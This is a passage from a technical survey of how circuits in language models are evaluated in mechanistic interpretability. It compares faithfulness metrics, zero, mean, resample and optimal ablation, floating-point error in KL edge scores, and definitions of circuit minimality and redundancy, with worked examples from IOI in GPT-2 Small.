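The score f can be negative or greater than 1. Rai and colleagues found a circuit for addition in Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on entity binding, where the prompt lists which object is in which box and the model has to name the object in one of them. The circuit scored −0.17. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on prompts with eight object-box pairs scored 1.06 on prompts with eight pairs and 1.98 on prompts with two. A score of 1.98 means that the circuit raised the logit difference above the empty circuit's by nearly twice as much as the full model did.

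A circuit can outperform the full model because ablation also removes components that make the right answer less likely, such as the negative name movers. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) explains its scores above 1 this way. A score falls below 0 when the components left in the circuit favour the wrong answer and the components that normally correct them have been ablated.

Extreme scores can also come from a small denominator. If the full model's logit difference is 0.2 and the empty circuit's is 0, a circuit with a difference of 0.5 scores 2.5 and one with a difference of −0.1 scores −0.5, though all these differences are small. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a score of 3.48 for one type of ambiguous sentence, which is hard to interpret without the raw logit differences.

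If the aim is to explain the model, a score of 1.98 is about as bad as 0.02. But someone who only wants a circuit that does the task well may prefer 1.98.

Averaging can also hide errors. Suppose the model's logit difference is 3 on each of two prompts, and the circuit's is 5 on one and 1 on the other. Both averages are 3, so f is 1, although the circuit is wrong by 2 on each prompt. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) gives a definition that avoids this by taking the absolute or squared difference between the model and the circuit on each prompt before averaging. KL also avoids it because it is never negative, so errors on different prompts cannot cancel.

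### Task accuracy

Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the circuit gives the right answer. In one version, the circuit only has to rank the right answer above a few listed alternatives, such as the other name in the sentence. In a stricter version, the right answer must be the most likely token in the whole vocabulary. Bayat Makou and colleagues report the strict version alongside KL, and how often the right token is in the top five and top ten.

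Accuracy is easy to understand and cannot go above 1. Another argument for it is that KL divergence puts too much emphasis on tokens irrelevant to the task. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) attributes this argument to earlier work and uses both accuracy and KL divergence. But accuracy is coarse. A circuit that favors "Mary" by 51 to 49 gets the same credit as one that favors it by 99 to 1.

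Accuracy against the correct labels measures how well a circuit does the task, but a faithful circuit should also repeat the model's mistakes. *Circuit Condensation*, which retrains models so that a behaviour depends on fewer components, reports a median circuit accuracy of 77.7% on subject-verb agreement, against 76.4% for the original models. If a model and a circuit each fail on 24 of 100 prompts, they could still disagree on as many as 48 of them. The circuits also diverged most from their own retrained models on this task, with a median KL divergence of 0.254 nats, compared with 0.048 on IOI.

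*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) scores a circuit against the model's own answer instead of the correct label, and reports agreement separately for the prompts the model gets right and those it gets wrong. This tests faithfulness better than ordinary accuracy does, because a circuit that contains only the helpful parts of the model should usually agree with the model when it is right and often disagree when it is wrong.

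### The same circuit under each measure

Suppose that after "John gave an apple to", the full model and a circuit give these probabilities:

| Next token | Full model | Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Mary | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| John | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| the | 0.20 | 0.60 |

Both consider "Mary" seven times as likely as "John", so both have a logit difference of ln 7, or 1.95. The circuit's normalized faithfulness is therefore exactly 1. The KL divergence is

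0.70 ln 2 + 0.10 ln 2 + 0.20 ln(1/3) ≈ 0.33 nats

and in the reverse direction it is about 0.38. The circuit is correct if accuracy only compares the two names, but wrong if it covers the whole vocabulary, because its top prediction is now "the".

The logit difference shows whether the circuit reproduces the model's preference between two particular answers, and KL divergence shows whether it reproduces the whole prediction. Accuracy shows whether the circuit gets the answer right, and agreement shows whether it gives the same answer as the model.

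The logit difference is the right measure for a narrow hypothesis. A researcher who wants to know how GPT-2 Small works out which of two people received the apple doesn't need to explain why the next word is a name at all. Other parts of the model may determine that, and selecting components by KL would add them to the circuit, making the mechanism of interest harder to see. But the logit difference can't show that the circuit reproduces the model's output on these sentences, since this circuit would usually continue with "the". It is also of little use for measuring compressibility on ordinary text, where there is usually no particular wrong answer to compare with.

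*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) measures faithfulness on a single token, dividing the circuit's probability for the model's answer by the full model's probability for it. In the example above this ratio is 0.5, so it detects the loss of probability that the logit difference misses. In a small model trained on children's stories, 11 neurons score 0.95 on the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", where the full model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98.

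Agreement on one prompt is weak evidence of faithfulness, whichever measure is used. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out that a circuit can compute a very different function from the model and still happen to match its output on that prompt. Korznikov and colleagues tested 15 more prompts but found a separate circuit for each, which doesn't address this concern.

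The measures also disagree on real circuits. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)* (Chen, He and Mesgarani, 2026) reports both KL and faithfulness, measured as normalized logit difference, for circuits made of learned features instead of neurons. On IOI in Llama 3.2 1B, with 50 features per prompt, two selection methods had almost the same KL, 1.32 and 1.33 nats, but their faithfulness was 0.15 and 0.27. In Gemma 2 2B, the method with the better KL had the worse faithfulness. The standard deviations are so large that neither result is much evidence of which method is better, but reporting only one measure could easily have given a different impression.

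Changing the measure doesn't guarantee that the better circuit gets the better score. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares pairs of circuits to see whether the one with the better faithfulness score also does better on the behaviour. KL, the logit difference and the difference in probabilities each misranked some pairs. For pairs of automatically discovered circuits in ordinary pretrained models, KL misranked 18% even under the ablation method with the fewest errors.

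### Normalizing KL

KL in nats is difficult to compare across tasks, because 0.3 nats is a small error if the empty circuit is 5 nats from the model and a large one if it is 0.4 nats away. One solution is to divide by the empty circuit's KL:

f_KL = 1 − KL(M ‖ C) / KL(M ‖ ∅)

*MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) trains a reinforcement learning agent to remove edges from GPT-2 Small. It measures this score at the answer position and uses it both in the agent's reward and to compare the agent's circuits with those of other methods. The score is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for the empty circuit. It can be negative but, unlike the normalized logit difference, it cannot exceed 1.

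f_KL depends heavily on the empty circuit. In the Mary and John example, suppose the empty circuit, with everything ablated using the name-swapped prompt, gives "Mary" 0.10, "John" 0.70 and "the" 0.20. Its output is 1.17 nats from the full model's, so the circuit being tested scores 0.71. If the counterfactual prompt instead uses a third name, and the empty circuit gives "Mary" and "John" 0.40 each, its output is only 0.25 nats from the full model's, and the same tested circuit scores −0.32. The normalized logit difference is 1 in both cases. A paper that reports f_KL should therefore also give the empty circuit's KL, so that readers can recover the tested circuit's KL in nats.

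*Circuit Compositions* compares tasks using the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead of KL, because KL is unbounded. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the mean of the two distributions' KL divergences from their average, and it cannot exceed ln 2. Dividing it by ln 2 and subtracting the result from 1 gives a score between 0 and 1. These scores still may not be comparable across tasks, because they don't account for how well the empty circuit scores on each task. The circuit in the example would score 0.88, while the empty circuit from the third-name prompt would score 0.90.

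In Khadka's results, scoring edges by their effect on KL did not consistently produce better circuits as judged by KL. With greedy selection from EAP-IG scores on IOI, circuits needed 1,000 edges to reach a normalized KL score of 0.9 when edges were scored by logit difference, and 1,500 when they were scored by KL. For naming a country's capital, scoring edges by KL reached 0.9 with 3,000 edges, while scoring them by logit difference fell just short. For completing the documentation of a Python function, scoring by logit difference reached 0.9 and scoring by KL fell short.

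### Rounding errors in KL edge scores

When researchers use KL to score individual edges, rounding errors can be larger than the scores. Ablating one edge out of 32,000 usually changes the output very little, and the median score on IOI in GPT-2 Small is about 0.0000009 nats. When two distributions are this close, the terms in the KL formula nearly cancel, so each is far larger than their sum. For example, if the model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.5001 and 0.4999 and the ablated model gives them 0.5 each, the terms are about +0.00010001 and −0.00009999, and the KL is 0.00000002. 32-bit floating point (FP32) stores a log-probability of this size with an error of up to 0.00000003, which is larger than the KL itself.

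Yang, Tang and colleagues measured the effect on circuit discovery in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (preprint, November 2026). They ablated edges one at a time with an existing software library and compared its scores with 64-bit calculations from the same logits. They counted a score as wrong if it was negative or off by more than 10%. They also tested FP16 and BF16, two 16-bit formats that save memory but keep only two or three significant digits. The last column shows how many of the true top 1,000 edges were in the library's top 1,000.

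| Task and model | Format | Wrong scores | Top 1,000 recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 Small | FP32 | 19.3% | 100% |
| | FP16 | 81.4% | 96.3% |
| | BF16 | 2.5% | 84.9% |
| Later year, GPT-2 Small | FP32 | 45.8% | 100% |
| | FP16 | 6.8% | 69.8% |
| Python documentation, 4-layer model | FP32 | 2.4% | 100% |
| | FP16 | 54.2% | 95.9% |
| IOI, GPT-2 Medium | FP32 | 58.8% | 100% |
| | FP16 | 81.1% | 37.5% |

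The high FP32 error rates matter little in practice. In the GPT-2 models, the errors occur in scores below about a millionth of a nat, and few researchers would keep edges with such low scores. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, a cut-off of 0.000001 nats led to the wrong decision on 84 edges, while a cut-off of 0.0001 nats led to none. Rounding should affect the scores of finished circuits even less. When Yang and colleagues compared a language model with compressed copies that differed from it by 0.1 to 1 nat, all the methods that gave a finite answer were accurate to within about 0.1%.

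In 16-bit formats, the errors do affect the circuit. In a sample of 29,999 edges from GPT-2 Medium (13% of the model's edges), a cut-off of 0.0001 nats with FP16 gave the wrong decision on 9,829. The share of wrong scores is a poor measure of how much the circuit changes, since BF16 had far fewer wrong scores than FP32 on IOI and still lost 15% of the top edges. The results for the 4-layer model are less reassuring than they look, because it has only 1,281 edges and most of them have to be in the top 1,000.

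Programmers often deal with negative KL values by setting them to zero, but this fixes very little. On IOI in GPT-2 Small with FP32, only 1,449 of roughly 6,300 wrong scores were negative. Yang and colleagues instead compute KL directly from the logits, with a formula in which nothing cancels:

KL(M ‖ C) = Σ_i p_C(i) [w_i e^(w_i) − e^(w_i) + 1], with w_i = ln[p_M(i) / p_C(i)]

C is the model with one edge ablated. The formula is equivalent to the usual one because both sets of probabilities add up to 1, but none of its terms can be negative. The code computes each w_i by subtracting one model's logits from the other's, before they are converted to rounded probabilities. With this method, no scores were wrong in FP32 and at most 0.02% were wrong in FP16. It recovered at least 99.9% of the top 1,000 edges in FP16 and 97.6% in BF16.

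The new formula cannot correct errors in the logits. Running GPT-2 in FP16 adds so much noise to the logits that even exact KL scores computed from them rank the edges quite differently from FP32, with a rank correlation of 0.63 for IOI in GPT-2 Small and 0.39 in GPT-2 Medium. When Yang and colleagues used the formula inside ACDC, the 16-bit circuits were not measurably closer to the FP32 circuit. For the GPT-2 models, running in FP32 matters more than changing the formula.

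## What replaces the removed components

Researchers can replace an ablated component's output with zero, an average, its value on another prompt, or a value fitted by optimization. These replacements leave different information in the model, so whether a circuit looks faithful or useless can depend on which one they use.

On a task like indirect object identification (IOI), a component's output contains some information that varies from prompt to prompt, such as which name occurs twice, and some that is the same on every prompt, such as the fact that a name should come next. Anyone testing an IOI circuit wants to remove the varying information. They also want to remove the constant information if they count working out that a name should come next as part of the behaviour.

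### Zero ablation

Zero ablation deletes a component's term from the residual stream, which removes both kinds of information. To pass the faithfulness test, a circuit has to perform the whole computation, including determining that the next word is a name.

Zero is an arbitrary replacement value. Suppose a head's output in some direction is between 9 and 11 on every prompt, and training has adjusted the later layers to a constant of about 10. Setting the output to 0 gives the later layers inputs that never occur in normal operation, and the model may fail for that reason alone. A low score therefore doesn't show that the circuit lacks anything relevant to the task.

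High scores can also mislead. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a paper on adapting models to languages with little training data, kept selected heads and set all others to zero. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, keeping only a comparison set of heads labelled "Near-zero" preserved the most accuracy in several languages, yet removing those heads did much less damage than removing the circuit's heads. The paper concludes that a good score under zero ablation can reflect redundancy or the removal of interfering heads.

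### Mean ablation

Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a dataset. For the head above, this average is about 10, so later layers still receive the constant they depend on and lose only the variation.

A component's mean output can still be a value it never produces. If a head outputs +5 when the first name is repeated and −5 when the second is, its mean is 0, and training did not determine how later layers should respond to 0. Li and Janson explain in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* that the mean is a good substitute if the rest of the model responds linearly to the component, but can be arbitrarily bad otherwise.

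"Mean ablation" also doesn't fully describe a method unless the researcher names the dataset. Arora and colleagues include the dataset in their definition, which sets each ablated node v to E_{d∼D}[v(d)], its average over texts d from a dataset D. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) averages over a separate set of arithmetic prompts, separately at each token position. This average retains whatever all arithmetic prompts have in common, such as the fact that the answer should be a number.

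*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram et al., 2025) instead averages over the whole pretraining distribution, which is Python code for its models. One task is to close a string with the matching quotation mark. Every prompt for this task contains an open string, so an average over those prompts would retain the information that a string is open. Averaging over Python code in general mostly removes that information, so the circuit has to detect the open string itself.

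The same applies to IOI, where an average over IOI-style prompts retains the information that a name should come next, but an average over web text would remove most of it. In this respect, a web-text mean is closer to zero ablation than to a task mean, though it should disturb the model less than zero ablation. A circuit could be faithful with the task mean and unfaithful with the web-text mean without either result being wrong.

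The choice of which task prompts to average over also matters. Wang and colleagues used prompts with three different names, which removes the information that a name is repeated. An average over ordinary IOI prompts would retain it.

Averaging by position is a problem when prompts differ in length. If only one prompt reaches the last position, the average there is that prompt's own value, so the ablation keeps the information it should remove. Li and Janson avoid this by pooling all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt.

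### Resample ablation

Resample ablation replaces a component's output with its output on another prompt. Researchers either draw that prompt at random from the dataset or write a matched counterfactual, such as the name-swapped IOI prompt. The model produces each of these replacement values on some text, and information shared by the two prompts stays in place. But the method also inserts information specific to the other prompt.

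Li and Janson distinguish two effects of ablation. Deletion is the loss of the original information, and spoofing is the insertion of misleading information. In one of their examples, a model has two possible inputs with different right answers, and a single component carries all the information about which input it received. If ablation only deleted this information, a sensible model would give each answer a probability of 50%, and the KL divergence from its normal output would be ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If the researcher instead inserts the component's value from the other input, the model gives the wrong answer a probability of 100%, and the KL divergence is infinite, even though the original information is equally absent in both cases.

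Spoofing can also combine values that are each normal but that no single prompt would produce together, as when the circuit carries signals about Mary and John while the other components carry signals about Sally. The mismatch is worse when the two prompts have different sentence structures. Li and Janson found that random resampling did relatively little damage on the task of picking a later year, where all prompts share one template, and much more on IOI, which uses several.

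Matched counterfactuals reduce the mismatch by changing only a few tokens, but not every behaviour allows them. For example, Li and Janson consider "Paris is a city in the country of" and "Paris is not a city in the country of". The added "not" shifts every later token by one position, so patching puts the output for "a" where the output for "city" should be. A matched counterfactual may also leave useful information in the model, because it shares so much with the original prompt.

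### Three circuits under different ablations

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, by Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders, turned these choices from a technical detail into a recognised problem. It lists six ways in which ablation experiments vary:

- how finely the researcher divides the model, for example into layers, heads or neurons
- whether the ablation applies to whole nodes, single edges or entire paths from input to output
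- the replacement value, which can be zero, a mean, a value from another prompt or the result of adding random noise
- whether the test distinguishes between token positions
- whether the researcher starts from the original prompt and disrupts it, or starts from the counterfactual prompt and restores original activations
- whether the intervention applies to the circuit or to everything outside it

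The paper compares seven earlier studies, no two of which made the same six choices. Choices that look equivalent can differ in where they let the signal travel. Ablating everything outside a circuit on the original prompt tests whether the circuit is enough, and ensures that the original signal travels only through it. Restoring the circuit's activations on the counterfactual prompt tests this too, but the restored signal can spread through edges outside the circuit.

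Miller and colleagues first re-tested the IOI circuit. The score here is the circuit's logit difference as a percentage of the full model's.

| Test of the IOI circuit | Score |
|---|---|
| Original test: ablate heads at specified positions, with means over three-name prompts | 87% |
| Ablate edges instead of heads | Much higher, with a median well over 100% |
| Resample from three-name prompts instead of averaging | Lower, though the difference is statistically significant only for heads |
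| Ignore the token positions the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Average over more three-name prompts | Higher |
| Divide on each prompt before averaging | Much higher |

Some combinations of these choices scored below 0%. The result for edges is especially problematic because Wang and colleagues described their circuit as edges at particular positions. In the test that best matched their description, the circuit exaggerated the model's preference, scoring nearly 150% on average.

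The number of prompts in the mean matters, probably because an average over a few prompts still resembles those prompts and so pushes the model towards specific wrong answers, as resampling does.

The circuit's score also depended on the order of the names. The answer is the first name in an ABBA prompt, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", and the second name in a BABA prompt, which begins "When John and Mary went to the store". The circuit scored consistently higher on BABA prompts, so its overall score depends on the proportion of each type.

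The last row of the table concerns only arithmetic. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts and divided the circuit's average by the model's. The alternative is to calculate a percentage for each prompt and average the percentages. Suppose the model's logit difference is 6 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 4 on the first and 1.5 on the second. The ratio of the averages is 2.75/3.25, or 85%. The per-prompt ratios are 67% and 300%, which average 183%.

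The second prompt dominates the average of ratios because its denominator is small. A few real IOI prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent, which makes the average of ratios a poor summary. The ratio of averages is more stable but lets errors in opposite directions cancel. Miller and colleagues also plot the spread across prompts. The middle half of scores could span up to 50 percentage points, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

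The second circuit they tested completes a Python function's documentation in a small attention-only model. In the original test, which resampled whole heads, the circuit gave the right answer on 58% of prompts, compared with 56% for the full model. Resampling edges instead gave a much lower score, while replacing their values with means gave a higher one. Distinguishing token positions lowered the score, the opposite of what happened with IOI. This suggests that the circuit relies on computation at positions its description leaves out.

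The third circuit recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball, in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. With mean ablation of the whole model, accuracy was about 33%, the rate expected from guessing among three sports. With resampling it was 0%, because the replacement prompt always names an athlete from a different sport. The circuit also scored 0% with resampling but did far better with mean ablation. The original study looked for where the model recalls the fact and did not claim to have found a full circuit, so the result doesn't refute it.

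### Does the ablation define the task?

Miller and colleagues conclude that the best circuit for a set of prompts is undefined until the researcher specifies the ablation, because the ablation partly determines the task. Their clearest evidence comes from a tiny transformer built with Tracr, a tool that compiles a known program into a model's weights. At each position, the transformer computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its attention heads uses an incoming edge only to receive the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. The circuit needs this edge under zero ablation, which destroys the positional information, but not under resampling, which preserves it.

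This difference had already distorted a comparison of discovery methods. Conmy and colleagues defined the correct circuits by zero ablation but tested three algorithms that used resampling, and all three seemed to miss edges. When Miller and colleagues defined the correct circuits by resampling and adapted all three algorithms to work on edges, each algorithm recovered the circuits perfectly.

The Tracr example supports the conclusion for information that stays constant across prompts. The edge belongs in the circuit only if finding token positions is part of the task. But this argument doesn't explain all of the paper's results. A mean and a resampled value from the same three-name prompts both retain what those prompts share, so they give the circuit the same task. Yet the scores differ, probably because of spoofing. The number of prompts in the average and the order of averaging don't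 change the task either. These are measurement problems, and some choices are better than others. Miller and colleagues accept this for edges and token positions, and say that researchers should test a circuit in the same terms they use to describe it.

One recommendation is to use zero ablation if the IOI circuit should include the mechanism that decides to output a name. This is questionable, because a circuit could contain that mechanism and still fail when the rest of the model is set to zero. Replacing activations with their mean over general text would remove most of the same information with less risk of abnormal activations.

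Later work has mostly responded by using the same ablation throughout a comparison or by repeating the experiment with a different one. *Circuit Condensation* takes the first approach and uses counterfactual values for all its circuits. It reports that switching to mean ablation reduced the score of Python documentation circuits to 0.00 in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. The paper states that its edge counts do not imply that a circuit works with everything else set to zero.

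Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found that setting the heads and MLP blocks in one task's circuit to zero hurt other tasks about as much as that task. This might have been an artifact of zero ablation, since removing constants that every task needs would damage all of them. But their conclusions held when they repeated their main experiments with mean ablation.

*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) found even closer agreement between replacement methods. It studied how a model learns from examples to give sums that are one too high. When the researchers ablated the relevant heads, the model always returned to ordinary addition, whether they replaced the heads' outputs with zeros, means or values chosen for each prompt.

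Both of these robust results come from ablating the circuit and leaving the rest of the model running. A faithfulness test keeps the circuit and ablates the rest, which is usually most of the model, so the replacement values have more influence. The results in *Circuit Condensation* are also consistent with sensitivity to these values growing as the share of ablated edges grows.

A circuit that researchers select under one ablation may do badly under another, even on the same texts. Bayat Makou and colleagues used resample ablation to discover circuits in five Pythia models. When they also tested the circuits with resample ablation, average accuracy ranged from 42% to 96% across the models. Accuracy was only 14% to 68% with mean ablation, and with zero ablation it fell to near chance in the three largest models.

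### Keeping components or keeping edges

A first-layer head in GPT-2 Small has 409 outgoing edges. If a discovery method selects only one of them, edge-level evaluation tests the circuit with just that edge. Source-level evaluation tests it with all 409, because it keeps every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one selected outgoing edge. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, most circuit studies use source-level evaluation, which is more permissive.

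One study tested whether word frequency affects which circuit a method finds for copying a repeated sequence. It also compared edge-level and source-level evaluation, using only the edges that appeared in the circuits for all five sets of words. Depending on the model, these shared edges were 12% to 62% accurate with edge-level evaluation and 51% to 99% accurate with source-level evaluation. The gap was 22 percentage points in the smallest model (70 million parameters) and 85 points in the largest (1.4 billion), where accuracy rose from about 12% to 97%.

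The 85-point figure applies to a deliberately incomplete set of edges. The full circuits in the largest model were 88% accurate on average with edge-level evaluation, so source-level evaluation could have added at most 12 points. The result shows that source-level evaluation can hide missing edges that the circuit needs, but not that published circuits are overrated by anywhere near 85 points.

Keeping extra edges does not always improve the score. The original test of the IOI circuit ablated whole heads, which amounts to source-level evaluation, and gave a lower logit difference than the edge-level test. Some of the extra edges must have reduced the model's preference for the right name. Whether the score goes up or down, a source-level test measures a larger circuit than the one the researcher selected. This matters especially for compressibility, because a paper could report a circuit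 of 1,000 edges after running the model with many times that number.

### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson propose choosing the replacement value that does the least damage. For a component A, they use the constant

a* = argmin_a E_x[L(M_A(x, a), M(x))]

where M(x) is the model's normal output on prompt x, M_A(x, a) is its output after replacing A's output with a, and L is the KL divergence between them. They start from the mean and adjust the constant by gradient descent.

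The argument for this method depends on the distinction between deletion and spoofing. Replacing A with a constant removes all the information A carried about the prompt, because the constant is the same for every prompt. Zero and the mean are constants too, so they cannot do less damage than the best constant. Random resampling cannot either, because the average damage from many values is at least as great as the damage from the best one. Any extra damage from these methods must therefore come from spoofing.

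Li and Janson ablated each head and MLP block of GPT-2 Small one at a time on IOI. The last column gives, for the median component, the damage from optimal ablation as a percentage of the damage from each of the other methods.

| Ablation | Mean damage (nats) | Optimal as % of this method |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% |
| Matched counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% |
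| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% |

Replacing a typical component with the optimal constant does only slightly less damage than replacing it with a matched counterfactual. But the average damage across components is more than eight times smaller, so a minority of components must account for most of the difference. The two methods rank components similarly, with a correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.590 between zero ablation and matched counterfactuals. Optimal ablation can therefore give much the same ranking as matched counterfactuals would for behaviours where nobody can write matched prompts.

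Optimal ablation also makes small circuits look much more faithful. For IOI circuits of 1,000 edges, the KL divergence from the full model was 32% lower than with matched counterfactuals, 62% lower than with mean ablation and 88% lower than with random resampling. Li and Janson selected the circuits separately for each ablation method, so these figures compare the best circuits they found under each one.

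The main objection to fitting the replacement values is that they may supply behaviour that the circuit lacks. When testing circuits, Li and Janson fit one constant for each component on the task itself, up to 19,000 numbers in total for GPT-2 Small. These constants cannot determine whether the answer is "Mary" or "John", but they can make names more likely in general. A circuit could therefore pass the test without the mechanism that makes the model output a name. A mean over task prompts has the same weakness, but it is not adjusted to improve the circuit's score.

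Constants can also change what the remaining components do. Suppose a neuron outputs max(0, s − 3), where s is a signal between 0 and 2 that depends on which name is repeated. In the full model the neuron always outputs 0 on this task. If the fitted constants add 3 to its input, it outputs s, and the circuit can solve the task by a route the full model never uses.

Li and Janson acknowledge that their method, optimal ablation, may activate mechanisms the model did not previously use. They think a model is unlikely to have many such mechanisms for a complex task, because they would waste capacity. But the backup name movers in GPT-2 Small do little until other heads fail, so mechanisms of roughly this kind exist even for IOI. Other ablations can activate them too, but only optimal ablation searches for replacement values that make the circuit succeed.

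Li and Janson offer the hand-built circuits as further evidence for their method, optimal ablation. They argue that these circuits reflect a thorough study of the model and probably contain the important components, so a good test should rate them highly. With optimal ablation, the best IOI circuit of the same size was only 29% closer to the full model than the hand-built one. With the other ablations, automatically selected circuits were 84–85% closer, despite having fewer edges. But fitted constants could produce the same pattern by compensating for a circuit's faults, which would make good and bad circuits harder to tell apart. One way to check would be to fit constants for random circuits of the same size and see how much their scores improve.

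Optimal ablation is also slow to compute, because the best constants depend on the circuit. Li and Janson trained the constants for 10,000 batches for each circuit they evaluated. ACDC would have to repeat this training for every edge it considers removing, which makes optimal ablation impractical for that kind of search. Methods that learn masks can train the constants at the same time as the masks.

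## Minimality and compressibility

Researchers use "minimal" in several senses, and a circuit that is minimal in the weaker ones can still contain parts it doesn't need. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, define four kinds of minimality. All four start from a yes-or-no test of faithfulness, such as whether the KL divergence from the full model is below 0.1 nats. A circuit that passes this test is:

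- quasi-minimal if it has at least one component whose removal makes it fail
- locally minimal if removing any single component makes it fail
- subset-minimal if removing any set of components, of any size, makes it fail
- cardinally minimal if no other circuit in the model passes with fewer components

The example is a toy model with six components and two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each of which is 0 or 1. Component v₁ outputs x₂, v₂ and v₃ both output x₁, v₄ and v₅ both output x₁ ⊕ x₂, and v₆ always outputs 0. Here ⊕ is "exclusive or", which gives 1 if two values differ and 0 if they match. The model combines all six outputs with ⊕, so equal terms cancel and x₂ is left. A circuit is faithful here only if it outputs x₂ for all values of x₁ and x₂.

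The whole model is quasi-minimal because it fails without v₁, but it isn't locally minimal because it works without v₆. The circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃} is locally minimal. Removing either v₂ or v₃ leaves the x₁ from the other uncancelled, and removing v₁ makes the output always 0. It isn't subset-minimal, because v₁ gives the right output by itself. The circuit {v₂, v₄} is subset-minimal, since x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂ and neither component works alone. It isn't cardinally minimal, because {v₁} is half its size. The circuit {v₁} is cardinally minimal.

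Wang and colleagues' minimality test is weaker than local minimality, because a head passes if it matters once some other set of heads has been removed. Their 26-head circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) is not subset-minimal, because the 13-head circuit inside it matches the model more closely.

### Searching for a minimal circuit

Circuits that meet stricter definitions of minimality take longer to find. For a quasi-minimal circuit, a researcher can list the components in any order and remove them from the end. Because the full model passes the faithfulness test and the empty circuit fails it, removing one more component must at some point make the circuit fail. Binary search finds such a point among GPT-2 Small's 32,491 edges in about 15 tests. To find a locally minimal circuit, the researcher has to go through the remaining edges repeatedly, removing unnecessary ones until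 every edge left is necessary, which could take around a billion tests.

Adding edges one at a time in order of score until the circuit passes also guarantees only quasi-minimality. The last edge added is necessary, but many of the others may not be.

A single greedy pass removes each component in turn if the circuit still passes the faithfulness test without it. This gives a subset-minimal circuit provided the test is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Language models can violate this condition because some components make the right answer less likely. With a tolerance of 0.2 on IOI, the 13-head circuit passes, but adding the other 13 heads raises the error to 0.46, so the larger circuit fails.

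Hadad and colleagues avoid this problem with a stricter test. The circuit must stay close to the model for every input in a continuous region, such as all slightly altered versions of an image, and for all replacement values that inputs in such a region could produce. A program called a verifier proves this for the whole region instead of sampling from it. The test is monotonic if the region for the replacement values includes the region for the inputs, and any mixture of activations from different inputs also counts as a possible replacement.

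They also calculate a lower limit on the size of a faithful circuit. For some small sets of components, any circuit that excludes the whole set is unfaithful. A faithful circuit must therefore include at least one component from each of these sets, and the limit is the fewest components that can meet this requirement. In some runs the greedy circuit was exactly this size, which proves that it was cardinally minimal.

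These guarantees cover small image classifiers, with neurons or convolutional filters as the components. Circuits that passed an ordinary test on sampled inputs were reliable across the whole region in only 10% to 47% of cases, depending on the dataset. The verified circuits were reliable in all cases and at most about a quarter larger on average, but each took 3 to 50 minutes to find instead of less than a second. Hadad and colleagues did not test language models and acknowledge that verifiers remain limited for state-of-the-art models. Even a verifier that could handle a language model might not help much with changes of wording, because a small region around one prompt's token vectors would not normally contain another prompt.

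### Redundancy

Backup components, such as the backup name movers in GPT-2 Small, take over only when others fail, so the smallest faithful circuit can leave them out and be incomplete.

Chen and colleagues analyse redundancy by treating connections as logic gates. In an AND gate, a component works only if all its inputs are present. In an OR gate, any one input is enough. In an ADDER gate, each input contributes a share of the effect.

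Their toy circuit has six edges. A₁ and A₂ feed B₁ through an AND gate, A₃ and A₄ feed B₂ through an OR gate, and B₁ and B₂ feed the output C through an ADDER gate. The smallest faithful circuit has five edges, because it can omit the edge from either A₃ or A₄. In general, the smallest faithful circuit needs every edge into the AND and ADDER gates but only one edge into each OR gate.

Chen and colleagues call a circuit complete if removing it from the model stops the behaviour. Cutting one edge disables an AND gate, but disabling an OR gate requires cutting all its edges. They conclude that the smallest complete circuit needs every edge of the OR and ADDER gates and one edge of each AND gate. This holds for each gate separately, but in the toy circuit as a whole, cutting just the two edges into C would stop the behaviour.

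By this definition, a complete circuit can still be unable to do the task. Wang and colleagues' definition rules this out because it requires the circuit to match the model whichever parts are knocked out, and also when none are. Under their definition, the toy circuit needs all six edges, and only the OR gate creates a conflict between small size and completeness.

OR gates can also create more than one smallest faithful circuit. Each two-input OR gate doubles the number of these circuits, so ten would give 1,024.

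The gates a method detects depend on how it patches. Ablating one edge on the original prompt reveals AND and ADDER edges, but has no effect on an OR gate whose other input still works. Restoring one edge on the counterfactual prompt reveals OR and ADDER edges, but is not enough to activate an AND gate. Chen and colleagues run both searches. Edges found by both belong to ADDER gates, those found only by ablation belong to AND gates, and those found only by restoration belong to OR gates. If one search is stricter, some ADDER edges end up in the wrong group.

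They report that OR gates in language models typically join backup routes for the same function. But the backup name movers don't quite fit this description, because they write little on a normal prompt. Restoring that small output on a counterfactual prompt would recover little of the answer, so this method could miss them too.

### Comparing circuits with chance

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) was an early attempt to replace judgements about circuits with statistical tests. It proposes three strict ones:

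- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit should be about as likely to outscore the model as the model is to outscore the circuit.
- Independence: after removing the circuit, the score of what remains should be unrelated to the full model's score.
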